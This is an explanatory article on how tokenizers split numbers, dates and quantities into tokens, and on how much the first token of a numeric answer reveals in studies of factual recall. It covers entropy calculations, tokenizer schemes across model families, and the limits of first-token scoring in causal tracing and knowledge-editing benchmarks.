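# Numbers, dates and quantities split across tokens in factual recall

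## How is a number split into tokens, and how is factual recall studied?

Large language models read and write text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a run of digits, and a long number usually takes several. A model therefore writes a birth year, a population or the date of a treaty in pieces, starting with the first digits. Researchers studying how models recall facts often examine only the first token of the answer. How much this can show about the recall of a number depends on where the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits the number.

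### Tokens and the probability of an answer

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary in which each entry is a string with an ID number. The model uses the ID to look up the token's vector. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), which presents fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, gives the vocabulary size of OpenAI's GPT-2 as 50,257 entries and GPT-4o's as about 200,000. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

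The probability of a whole answer follows from the chain rule. For a query q and an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₙ,

P(a₁, …, aₙ | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

GPT-4's tokenizer splits the answer 1997 into two tokens, 199 and 7. If a model assigns 199 a probability of 0.9, and assigns 7 a probability of 0.4 when it follows 199, the probability of the full year is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Researchers can measure the second probability by putting the correct 199 in the text themselves and checking the model's prediction for the next token, which is called teacher forcing.

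Strictly, the product should also include the probability that something other than a digit comes next, since otherwise the number continues. This matters most when each digit is its own token. For example, in *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on making models choose among numbered options, options 1 and 10 share their first token and differ only at the next, which is a closing bracket for 1 and a 0 for 10.

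### Three ways to cut up digits

Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte pair encoding (BPE). As *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes, BPE starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Before merging, a separate rule usually splits the text into chunks, for instance where letters are followed by digits, and no merge can cross a chunk boundary. Schemes for tokenizing numbers differ mainly in this rule.

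GPT-2's tokenizer keeps a run of digits together, whatever its length, along with any space before it, and then BPE merges determine how the run is split into tokens. The splits depend mostly on how often strings appear in the training text and have little to do with decimal notation. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) reports that 916 of the first 10,000 integers have their own token, including every integer up to 521 and every year from 1930 to 2020. Other integers split in different places, even when they are consecutive. For example, 2249 becomes 2 and 249, 2250 becomes 22 and 50, and 2251 becomes 225 and 1. GPT-3 used the same scheme, and Singh and Strouse found that GPT-J, Gopher, Chinchilla, Claude 2.1 and the first OLMo also used plain BPE on numbers.

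A simpler scheme splits every number into single digits, so 2164 becomes 2, 1, 6, 4, and ten tokens are enough to write any whole number. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 1 and 2 use this scheme.

As a compromise, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits, counting from the left. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) gives the examples of 2164, which becomes 216 and 4, and 216456, which becomes 216 and 456. Every number of a given length now splits the same way, but a chunk's value depends on how many digits follow it, so 216 stands for 2,160 in the first number and 216,000 in the second. Altıntaş and colleagues remark that groups of three may work better for mathematics than for dates.

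A three-digit cap allows three-digit tokens but doesn't guarantee that the vocabulary contains them. In an example from Altıntaş and colleagues, the rule splits 12345 into 123 and 45, but if the vocabulary lacks 123, the result is 1, 23 and 45. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, reports a more extreme case in which a tokenizer trained under GPT-4o's rule with a different algorithm, UnigramLM, ended up with no multi-digit tokens. GPT-4 avoids the problem because its vocabulary contains every string of one, two or three digits. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that Llama 3 has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999, while GPT-2 has single tokens for 819 of them.

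A tokenizer can also group digits from the right, as people group thousands. TokEval includes a variant that does this, splitting 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. Commas have the same effect in GPT-4's tokenizer, since none of its tokens mixes digits with commas. Singh and Strouse used commas to change the grouping without changing the model, and GPT-3.5's accuracy at adding seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Commas also matter for recall, because a population written as 8336817 starts with the token 833, while 8,336,817 starts with 8.

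The table shows four answers as they would appear mid-sentence, where ␣ marks a space and a dot separates tokens. The splits follow from the vocabularies described above and the cutting rules in Docs.rs' *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the source code of a tokenizer library.

| Text | GPT-2: irregular chunks | Qwen 2.5 and 3: one digit per token | GPT-4, Llama 3, OLMo 2: up to three digits from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
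| ␣1997 | ␣1997 | ␣ · 1 · 9 · 9 · 7 | ␣ · 199 · 7 |
| ␣173026 | several chunks, at places set by the merges | ␣ · 1 · 7 · 3 · 0 · 2 · 6 | ␣ · 173 · 026 |
| ␣8,336,817 | ␣8 · , · 336 · , · 817 (817 may break further) | ␣ · 8 · , · 3 · 3 · 6 · , · 8 · 1 · 7 | ␣ · 8 · , · 336 · , · 817 |
| ␣July 20, 1969 | ␣July · ␣20 · , · ␣1969 | ␣July · ␣ · 2 · 0 · , · ␣ · 1 · 9 · 6 · 9 | ␣July · ␣ · 20 · , · ␣ · 196 · 9 |

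Tokens for English words normally include the leading space, as ␣July does in every column. Among the rules that Docs.rs lists, only the one for GPT-2 and GPT-3 also joins a space to digits. A model with one of the newer tokenizers therefore has to produce a separate space token after "was born in" before any digit, unless the prompt already ends in a space. Some tokenizers add a space token even to a number that stands alone. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts two tokens for the lone digit 9 in Mistral and Phi, and one in Gemma, Qwen and Llama 3.

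### Which models use which scheme

Developers split numbers into tokens in different ways, but groups of up to three digits are common among recent models. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o3 and open-weight gpt-oss use them, as do Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-4. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the Allen Institute for AI took OLMo 2's vocabulary and its rule for splitting text from GPT-4's tokenizer. Olmo 3 still groups digits mainly in threes.

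The evidence for Anthropic's Claude models is indirect because the company's public token counter returns the total number of tokens but not their boundaries. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) extended a number one digit at a time and recorded the total. In September 2026, the count rose at the first, fourth and seventh digits, and so on up to the fortieth, as it would if digits were grouped in threes from the left. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, and the space before the digits counted as a separate token.

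Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma still split numbers into single digits. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) describes Qwen3 as processing numbers mostly character by character, and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) lists every Gemma generation up to the third as using single digits.

Models in the same family can split numbers differently, though. Llama switched from single digits to groups of three between its second and third generations. DeepSeek's early coding and mathematics models split off every digit, while DeepSeek V3 and R1 group up to three. *Delta Tokenizer* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses V3's tokenizer with some added special tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues list Tekken, Mistral's newer tokenizer, as splitting numbers into digits, while Docs.rs lists it as using GPT-4's rule. Anyone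 comparing two models on numeric recall therefore needs to check the tokenizer of each exact version.

### The date fragmentation ratio

A date has parts, and a tokenizer can cut across them. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, score the damage by comparing a tokenizer's output with an ideal split into year, month and day:

F = 0.10 × split + 0.10 × delimiter + 0.05 × (N − N_b) + 0.30 × θ.

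Here "split" is 1 if the tokenizer breaks up a component of the date and 0 if it does not, and "delimiter" is 1 if the tokenizer loses the original separators. N is the tokenizer's number of tokens and N_b is the ideal number. The last term, θ, is one minus the cosine similarity between the token counts of the tokenizer's split and the ideal split, so it reaches 1 when the two have no token in common.

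The date 27 October 1606, written as 10271606 in American order without separators, would ideally be split into 10, 27 and 1606. Llama 3 splits it into 102, 716 and 06, which is the right number of tokens, but none match the ideal split, and the ratio F is 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40. Qwen and Gemma split the date into eight single digits, which should give 0.65 by the same sum, but the paper prints 0.55, the value without the split penalty. Averaged over dates from four periods, F ranges from 0.15 for OLMo to 0.63 for Llama 2, with Llama 3 at 0.29 and Qwen and Gemma at 0.55.

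Bhatia and colleagues also report that models answer questions about dates less accurately when the ratio is higher, with a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four periods. Some readers might not rely on that figure because the models differ so much in size, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The OLMo entry splits 10271606 into 10, 27, 16 and 06, but OLMo 2's tokenizer cannot produce that split because it cuts after every third digit. The accuracies come from OLMo 2, so the comparison seems to pair OLMo 2's answers with its predecessor's tokenizer. Bhatia and colleagues themselves call the metric "not rigorously evaluated", and it describes dates that a model reads in a prompt, whereas recall requires the model to write them.

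### How researchers trace a recalled fact

Studies of recall usually break a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is Beats Music, the relation is ownership and the answer is Apple. The answer can also be a number. In "Marie Curie was born in", the relation is year of birth and the answer is 1867.

To follow what happens between query and answer, researchers look inside the network. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, holds a vector for each token position at each layer, and this vector is the hidden state. Every layer adds two updates to it:

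hidden state at layer ℓ = hidden state at layer ℓ − 1 + attention update + MLP update.

Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on one position at a time. The model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last position at the top layer.

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, trained linear probes to tell whether two differently written dates were the same day. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Activation patching tests more directly whether the model uses the information, by replacing or editing a hidden state during a run and recording how the output changes. Attention knockout stops one position from attending to another over a range of layers. If the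 probability of the answer drops, the prediction depended on that connection. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to produce a ranked list of tokens.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) set out the standard three-step account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They ran about 1,200 queries each through GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and kept only queries that the model answered correctly.

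1. **The early layers enrich the subject.** At the last token of the subject's name, the hidden state comes to hold many things associated with the subject. For Iron Man, the logit lens on GPT-2 gives Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark, among others. In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject, judging by Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off a stretch of early MLP updates cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention updates cut it by less than 30%.
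2. **The relation passes to the last position.** Blocking the last position from reading the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45%. The effect peaked at earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject, which lowered the probability by up to 60%.
3. **The last position reads out the answer.** In GPT-2, for 68.2% of queries, at least one attention update to the last position had the eventual answer as its top token. When Geva and colleagues patched in subject states from early layers, before enrichment was complete, this rate fell by up to half.

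The account describes most queries, but in about a third, no attention update had the answer as its top-ranked token, and the MLPs sometimes extracted it instead. Geva and colleagues also caution that the logit lens only approximates what a hidden state encodes, especially in early layers, and that a knockout can miss information that moved between positions in a layer below the blocked ones.

Both models have older vocabularies with single tokens for common years, so the logit lens can show a year as one token. The token 2020 is on GPT-2's list for Iron Man, and 2016 is on GPT-J's list for Chromecast, Google's streaming device. The logit lens could never show a four-digit year as one token in Qwen or Llama 3, because their vocabularies contain no such tokens.

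Throughout their experiments, Geva and colleagues treat the token the model predicts right after the query as the answer, even when it is only the start of a word, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Under this first-token convention, researchers judge or trace recall by the answer's first token alone. For a birth year of 1997, ignoring any separate space token, this means tracing the whole year in GPT-2, "199" in Llama 3 and "1" in Qwen.

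## How much of a number does its first token reveal?

If a birth year is 1997, a first token of 199 narrows the answer to ten years, while a first token of 1 still leaves a thousand. Information theory measures this difference in bits. How much the first token reveals depends on where the tokenizer splits the number and which answers were plausible before the model wrote anything.

### Surprisal and entropy

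An outcome with probability p has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits. An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds a bit. Multiplying probabilities means adding surprisals, so the surprisal of an answer is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. In the earlier example of 199 and 7, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the surprisals are 0.15 and 1.32 bits, for a total of 1.47 bits for the full year.

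Entropy is the average surprisal over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Claude Shannon introduced this measure of uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For n possible outcomes, it reaches its maximum of log₂ n when all are equally likely. Shannon also required that breaking a choice into successive choices leave the total uncertainty unchanged. For example, three options might have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Choosing between the first option and the other two has an uncertainty of 1 bit. Half the time, a second choice follows, with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an uncertainty of 0.92 bits. The total is 1 + ½ × 0.92 = 1.46 bits, the same as for choosing among all three at once.

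A tokenizer breaks up the choice of a number in just this way. For an answer A made of tokens a₁ to aₙ,

H(A) = H(a₁) + H(a₂ | a₁) + … + H(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

Each term after the first is a conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about a token given the earlier ones. The tokenizer affects how the bits are divided among the tokens but not their total, as long as it splits each number in only one way.

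The probabilities in these sums are those assigned by someone who knows what kind of answer to expect but nothing about the entity. A token's base rate is how often a model with only that knowledge would get the token right. A token's conditional entropy is therefore the most that knowing the entity can reduce the token's surprisal on average. If the first token carries 0 bits, predicting it correctly is no evidence that the model knows anything about the entity.

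### Birth years

Suppose birth years are spread evenly over 1900 to 1999. There are 100 possible answers, so the entropy is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. If the tokenizer splits 1997 into 19 and 97, the first token carries 0 bits, because every year in the range starts with 19, and the second carries all 6.64. If the split comes after the third digit, as in GPT-4 and Llama 3, the 199 identifies one of ten decades and the 7 identifies one of ten years within it, so each token carries 3.32 bits. If each digit is its own token, as in Qwen, the 1 and the first 9 carry 0 bits and the last two digits carry 3.32 bits each.

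Extending the range back to 1800 doubles the number of years, which adds exactly one bit for the choice of century. The token containing the second digit carries that bit. This is the first token if the tokenizer starts the year with 19 or 199, and the second if it splits the year into single digits.

Real birth years are less evenly spread. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) took birth years and other numbers from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked models questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" They print a random sample of ten people, born in 1590, 1796, 1830, 1919, 1924, 1927, 1930, 1934, 1937 and 1957. The last row of the table is calculated as if these ten years were the only possible answers, each equally likely. All figures are in bits, and some rows differ from their totals by 0.01 because of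 rounding.

| Birth years | Total | 19 · 97 | 199 · 7 | 1 · 9 · 9 · 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1999, evenly spread | 6.64 | 0 + 6.64 | 3.32 + 3.32 | 0 + 0 + 3.32 + 3.32 |
| 1800–1999, evenly spread | 7.64 | 1 + 6.64 | 4.32 + 3.32 | 0 + 1 + 3.32 + 3.32 |
| Ten people from Wikidata | 3.32 | 1.36 + 1.97 | 2.65 + 0.68 | 0 + 1.36 + 1.29 + 0.68 |

The sample is too small to show how much information the last digit carries. Only two decades, the 1920s and the 1930s, contain more than one of the ten people's births, so the first three digits usually identify the year. A sample of thousands would include many births in every year of recent decades, and the last digit would carry close to 3.32 bits.

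The sample gives a realistic picture of the century, with seven of the ten people born in the 1900s. A model that always wrote 19 would get a two-digit first token right 70% of the time, and one that always wrote 193 would get a three-digit first token right 30% of the time. A model that always gave the same full year would be right for at most one of the ten people.

The opening 1 carries no information in any of the three rows, but the first digit is informative when answers fall on both sides of the year 2000. Heinzerling and Inui's sample of ten death years includes 2011, 2016 and 2263, the last for the *Star Trek* character Spock. Because three of the ten answers start with 2, the first digit carries 0.88 bits.

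Irregular vocabularies, such as the one in the OLMo example from Bhatia and colleagues, produce the split into 19 and 97. GPT-2 has a single token for each year from 1930 to 1999, so the first token carries all 6.13 bits for birth years spread evenly over that range. The same experiment on first tokens can thus capture all the information about a birth year in GPT-2, half in Llama 3 and none in Qwen.

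### Populations and other quantities

Each digit in a four-digit year has a fixed place value, but populations vary in their number of digits. Wikidata gives the population of Akhisar, a town in Turkey, as 173026, which GPT-4's tokenizer splits into 173 and 026. The first token gives the leading digits but not the scale, which depends on how many digits follow.

The scale becomes clear only as the number continues. If a three-digit first chunk is followed by a one-digit chunk, the number has four digits, and if the next chunk has two digits, the number has five. If the next chunk has three digits, such as 026, the number has at least six, and it is complete only when something other than a digit follows. When each digit is its own token, the length is unknown until the number ends.

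In *NumeroLogic*, Schwartz, Choshen and colleagues (2024) describe the same difficulty for a model reading a number from left to right, since an opening 1 may stand for one, a thousand or a million. They tried writing the number of digits first, so that 42 becomes 2:42. This format moves the uncertainty about scale to the start of the answer, because the model has to write the length before the value.

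Similar first chunks can therefore belong to very different quantities. In Heinzerling and Inui's sample, High Wycombe in England has 120,256 people and Republika Srpska, part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, has 1,228,423. When these numbers are written without commas, their first chunks are 120 and 122, although the second population is about ten times the first.

The leading digits of quantities are also not evenly spread. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as populations and river lengths, the leading digit d follows Benford's law:

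P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

Benford's law gives 1 a 30.1% probability of being the first digit and 2 a probability of 17.6%, falling to 4.6% for 9. Numbers whose logarithms are evenly spread follow it, because the distance from 1 to 2 on a logarithmic scale is much greater than the distance from 9 to 10. The law does not hold for birth years or adult heights, which cover too narrow a range. Datasets that exclude entries below a minimum size can also deviate from it.

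Under Benford's law, a leading digit has an entropy of 2.88 bits, compared with 3.17 if all nine digits were equally likely. Brilliant's *Benford's Law* counts the leading digits of the populations of 3,142 US counties and finds that 956 start with 1 and 148 with 9. The full set of counts gives an entropy of 2.86 bits, close to the Benford value. Someone who knew nothing about the counties could guess 1 every time and be right for 30% of them.

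Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found in *Benford's Curse* that digit frequencies in Olmo-mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, closely followed Benford's law. They found that models' wrong answers leaned towards small digits too.

Tokenizers that group digits in threes call for the version of Benford's law that covers several digits at once. *A Short Introduction to the Mathematical Theory of Benford's Law* gives the probability that a number starts with a given string of digits as log₁₀(1 + 1/k), where k is the string read as a whole number. For 314, this is log₁₀(315/314), or 0.00138. Over all k from 100 to 999, the entropy of a three-digit first token is 9.51 bits.

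If a population is known to have six digits, its total entropy under this law is 19.47 bits. A first chunk such as 173 carries 49% of that, and a single leading digit carries only 15%. These shares understate how useful the first chunk is, because entropy doesn't depend on how large an error is. A first chunk of 173 places the population between 173,000 and 173,999, a range of less than 1% of its value. The remaining half of the bits distinguishes numbers that most readers would treat as the same.

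### Length, scale and commas

When a number's scale is unknown, uncertainty about the scale adds to the total uncertainty about the number. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, prove that the entropy of a model's whole output equals the expected sum of its uncertainty at each step, with stopping counted as one of the options. They divide this total into uncertainty about the length and uncertainty about the content given the length. They study the diversity of whole responses, but the same division works for a number, which ends when the model produces a token that is not part of it. If each digit is its own token, uncertainty about a whole number's length is the same as uncertainty about its scale.

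Suppose that populations have four, five, six or seven digits with equal probability and that their leading digits follow Benford's law at every length. The scale then carries 2 bits and the digits carry an average of 17.81, for a total of 19.81. The table shows how much of this the first token carries, ignoring any separate space token.

| How the number is written | Bits in the first token | Of these, bits about the scale |
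|---|---|---|
| Groups of three, no commas (1228423 starts with 122) | 9.51 | 0 |
| Groups of three, with commas (1,228,423 starts with 1) | 6.86 | 1.50 |
| Single digits, with or without commas | 2.88 | 0 |

When numbers are written with commas, the first token is shorter on average, but its length helps show how many digits the number has. In this example, a three-digit first token means the number has six digits, a two-digit token means it has five, and a one-digit token means it has either four or seven. Heinzerling and Inui's sample gives a population of 8,914 for the German town of Plön and 8,000,000 for the Lebanese, and both numbers start with the token 8.

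The first token of Akhisar's population is 173 with or without a comma. The comma does change the second token, because a comma after 173 shows that the number is at least 173,000. An experiment that compares first tokens across populations should therefore use one format, or it will mix tokens that carry different kinds of information.

### Dates

A full date has a year, a month and a day, and conventions differ on which comes first. If every day from 1900 to 1999 is equally likely, leaving out 29 February, a date has an entropy of 15.16 bits, with 6.64 for the year and 8.51 for the day within the year. The table shows what the first token carries when 20 July 1969 appears in different formats, again ignoring any separate space.

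| Format | Groups of up to three digits | Single digits |
|---|---|---|
| July 20, 1969 | July: 3.58 bits | July: 3.58 bits |
| 20 July 1969 | 20: 4.95 bits | 2: 2.33 bits |
| 1969-07-20 | 196: 3.32 bits | 1: 0 bits |
| 07201969 | 072: 5.36 bits | 0: 0.81 bits |
| 20071969 | 200: 5.76 bits | 2: 1.79 bits |

By this measure, the day-first format has a more informative first token than the year-first format in both kinds of tokenizer. But a first token of 20 gives only the day of the month and leaves all hundred years open, while 196 places the event in one decade. Someone studying whether a model knows roughly when an event happened would learn more from 196, even though it carries fewer bits. The order also determines which parts of the date the model has already written when it reaches the year, which may affect what it can recall.

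When digits are grouped in threes, dates without separators have the most informative first tokens in the table, because these tokens span two parts of the date. The token 072 contains the month and the first digit of the day, while 200 contains the day and the first digit of the month. A correct first token would then mean that the model has part of both the day and the month, but a wrong one would not show which it had missed.

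The figures for month names assume that each name is one token, which is usual in English but may not hold in other languages and calendars. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tokenizers split non-Gregorian dates into more fragments than Gregorian ones, partly because their month names are rarer. If a name takes several tokens, the first carries at most the 3.58 bits that identify the month, and less if two months start with the same token.

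### Format, rough size and exact value

A first token can reveal the format of the answer, its rough size or its exact value, so predicting that token correctly means something different in each case.

A first token that only reflects formatting is the least informative. In Llama 3 and Qwen, the first token is a separate space, which shows only that a numeral is likely to follow. When Qwen gives the birth year of someone born in the twentieth century, the next two tokens are 1 and 9, so the first token that depends on the individual is the fourth, which gives the decade. A researcher who strictly applied the first-token convention would be studying how the model recognizes that the question calls for a number.

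The format can also vary from answer to answer, which adds uncertainty that the calculations above leave out. Heinzerling and Inui added "One word answer only" to their prompts to keep answers in a consistent form. Llama 2 gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000, but when they edited its hidden states to push the answer upwards, it produced "1.3 billion" and "7.5 billion". In answers like these, the scale comes last, as a word, so an opening 7 could begin either 7,500 or 7.5 billion.

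A first token of 199 places a birth year in the 1990s, which a model could infer from the person's generation. For a population, a first token of 173 gives the rough size only if the scale is also known. A reader might infer the scale from general knowledge, since a town is unlikely to have 1.73 million people, but the token does not contain it.

A correct first token also guarantees little about the exact value. In an extreme case from arithmetic, Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 to add long numbers written without commas. When the sum had more digits than either of the numbers being added, the model got only 8.25% of the answers fully right. In nearly all the others, the first token, which contained three digits, was correct and the next digit was wrong. First-token scoring would have marked almost all of those answers as correct. The rate does not carry over to factual recall, which is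 a different process from addition.

The first token reveals most or all of the answer when the number is short enough to fit in it. Heinzerling and Inui's sample of ten elevations, in metres, runs from 8 for Demmin in Germany to 1,688 for Butte in Montana. Nine have at most three digits, so GPT-4's tokenizer encodes each as one token. Only Butte's needs two, 168 and 8. A first token of 168 could therefore be a complete elevation or the start of a four-digit one, depending on the next token.

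A count known to be between 1 and 999, with every value equally likely, has an entropy of 9.96 bits. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes puts all of this in the first token, while one that splits numbers into single digits puts 3.17 bits there and leaves 6.79 for the later digits and where the number ends. For counts known to be below ten, such as the number of planets in the Solar System, both tokenizers put the whole answer in the first digit token.

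## What do first-token experiments measure when the answer is a number?

The first-token convention comes from work on facts whose answers mostly fit in one token. Applying it to longer numbers causes several kinds of error.

### From single-token answers to first tokens

LAMA, an early benchmark, allowed only one-token answers. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) as a collection of facts written as sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled the blank correctly. To compare six models fairly, they let each one choose only from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all their vocabularies shared.

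Because of this restriction, Petroni and colleagues used only three of the five relations in one of their sources, a Google collection of about 60,000 facts from Wikipedia. They kept place of birth, place of death and date of birth, and left out the other two because most of the answers took several tokens. A single token can hold a year but not a full date, so the answers to the date-of-birth questions can only have been years. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) counts 1,825 of these questions among the 5,527 facts that LAMA takes from this source.

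In LAMA, the first token was therefore the whole year, and a model that knew only the century got no credit. Scores on birth dates were very low. In *XLM-K* (2021), the top answer from five versions of a multilingual model was the correct birth date for 0.6% to 1.0% of people and the correct birthplace for 9.3% to 15.6%. Guessing at random from a hundred equally likely years would do about as well on the dates.

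Later studies looked inside models that write text from left to right. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that takes three runs. In the first run, GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the subject's tokens, which usually damages the prediction. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one hidden state to its saved value. The effect of that state is

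indirect effect = P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of these points.

Causal tracing measures the answer's probability in the next-token prediction, so it suits single-token answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) used the same procedure to trace facts in newer models and kept only those for which the first predicted token was the full answer. That filter would exclude every four-digit year in Llama 3 or Qwen.

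Meng and colleagues also developed ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer to replace a fact with a new one, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME optimizes a vector to make the new answer as probable as possible. The calculation can include every token of a multi-token answer, each given the correct earlier ones, so editing, unlike tracing, is not limited to single-token answers. To test their edits, the researchers built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements.

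Geva and colleagues took their queries from CounterFact and accepted the start of a word as the answer. But for one of their measures, they removed common words and word pieces from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, then compared what was left with a hidden state's top tokens. A year that is a single token in GPT-2 could count towards this measure, but the second half of a split year presumably could not.

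Another line of work tries to replace the model's recall of a relation with a simple formula. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) approximates the step from subject to answer as

o ≈ W s + b,

where s is the subject's hidden state in an earlier layer, o is the hidden state from which the model predicts the answer, and W and b are fixed for each relation. The approximation is faithful if it leads to the same prediction as the model's own computation. It beat random guessing on the relations tested, but was less faithful on some, such as naming a company's chief executive. A follow-up on word forms, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), describes o as the state that predicts the next token. The formula therefore produces one token, which for a longer answer can only be the first. For birth years in Llama 3, a formula could be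 perfectly faithful and still give only the decade.

### Why researchers stop at the first token

The convention has practical advantages. In LAMA, single tokens let researchers compare models with different vocabularies. In tracing experiments, researchers can follow one probability, that of the first token, while they change thousands of hidden states. Averaging over facts is also simpler when every fact has one answer position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe a similar problem with prompts of different lengths, where the same position can have a different role in each example.

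Later tokens are also harder to interpret. Once 199 is in the text, the model can use both those digits and the person's name to predict the last digit, so an experiment has to separate their effects. If the model generates the whole answer itself, an early mistake changes the context for every later token.

Scoring only the first token saves little compute, because with teacher forcing a single run gives the model's predictions for every token of the answer. But for many names, the first token determines the rest, so researchers lose little by stopping there.

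### How long the answers are in editing benchmarks

The convention makes little difference in a dataset where nearly every answer is one token. Park and Jo counted the tokens in the new answers that CounterFact's edits are supposed to insert. With both Llama 3's and Qwen 2.5's tokenizers, 20,534 answers had one token, 343 had two and none had more.

These counts also rule out years as new answers, because a four-digit year takes at least four tokens in Qwen. The original answers should not be years either, since each edit swaps one answer for another of the same kind. The three-step account of recall by Geva and colleagues rests on CounterFact queries, so it probably describes how models recall names and other words, and it may not hold for numbers.

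To study longer answers, Park and Jo used 54 relations from KAMEL, a set of facts from Wikidata, that have a single answer for each subject. In Llama 3, 84% of the 53,287 answers they counted had two or more tokens. They then edited facts in four models with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that changes several layers. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 generate text from left to right, while LLaDA and Dream are masked diffusion models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, not necessarily in order. The table shows how often the edited model produced the complete new answer, with 200 facts for each answer length.

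| Tokens in the new answer | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| 2 | 95% | 99% | 60% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 97% | 33% | 47% |
| 4 | 89% | 95% | 27% | 34% |

Editing success fell slightly with answer length in the left-to-right models and sharply in the diffusion models. Park and Jo attribute the sharp fall to optimizing each edit only for an entirely blank answer, when the model also has to predict the remaining tokens after some are filled in. When they included partly filled answers in the optimization, LLaDA's success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73%.

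Most of this problem would have gone unnoticed in tests on CounterFact alone. LLaDA's overall success rate on 500 CounterFact facts was 91%, even though only 7 of the 12 edits with two-token answers worked.

For answers of two to four tokens, 60% to 74% of LLaDA's failed edits produced at least one correct token in the correct position. In one case, the new answer was "trance", which the tokenizer splits into "tr" and "ance", and the model wrote "trit". First-token scoring would count "trit" as a success, just as it would count 1993 as correct for someone born in 1997.

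The token counts suggest that KAMEL's answers include few ordinary years. Including the space before it, a plain number of three to six digits takes two or three tokens in Llama 3 and at least four in Qwen. If such numbers were common, Qwen would have far fewer answers of up to three tokens than Llama 3. Qwen has 31,412 and Llama 3 has 31,670, a difference of 258, or 0.5% of the set. Years therefore make up at most about 0.5% of the set, unless differences in how the two tokenizers split other words offset the effect of the numbers. Full dates and very long numbers could still be present, because they take four or more tokens in both tokenizers.

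The edits in Qwen cannot have involved years, because a year with its space takes five tokens and the test stopped at four. The results by length are therefore mainly about words. Numbers could well behave differently, because the end of a word can often be predicted from its beginning, while a year that starts with 199 can still end in any of ten digits.

### Credit for knowing only the century

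Suppose a test asks for the birth years of 100 people, one born in each year from 1900 to 1999. A model that has learned only the century answers 1950 every time. If the tokenizer puts the first two digits of each year in the first token, the model's first-token accuracy is 100%. If it puts the first three digits there, first-token accuracy is 10%, because the token is correct only for the ten people born in the 1950s. Exact-match accuracy is 1% in both cases, because only one person was born in 1950.

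The table adds a model that gets each person's decade right but always outputs the same last digit. The first-token columns exclude any separate space token.

| What the model knows | First token is 1 | First token is 19 | First token has three digits | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 100% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Decade | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

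With three-digit tokens, first-token accuracy is lower for the model that knows only the century, but perfect for the model that knows only the decade. With single-digit tokens, all three models score perfectly.

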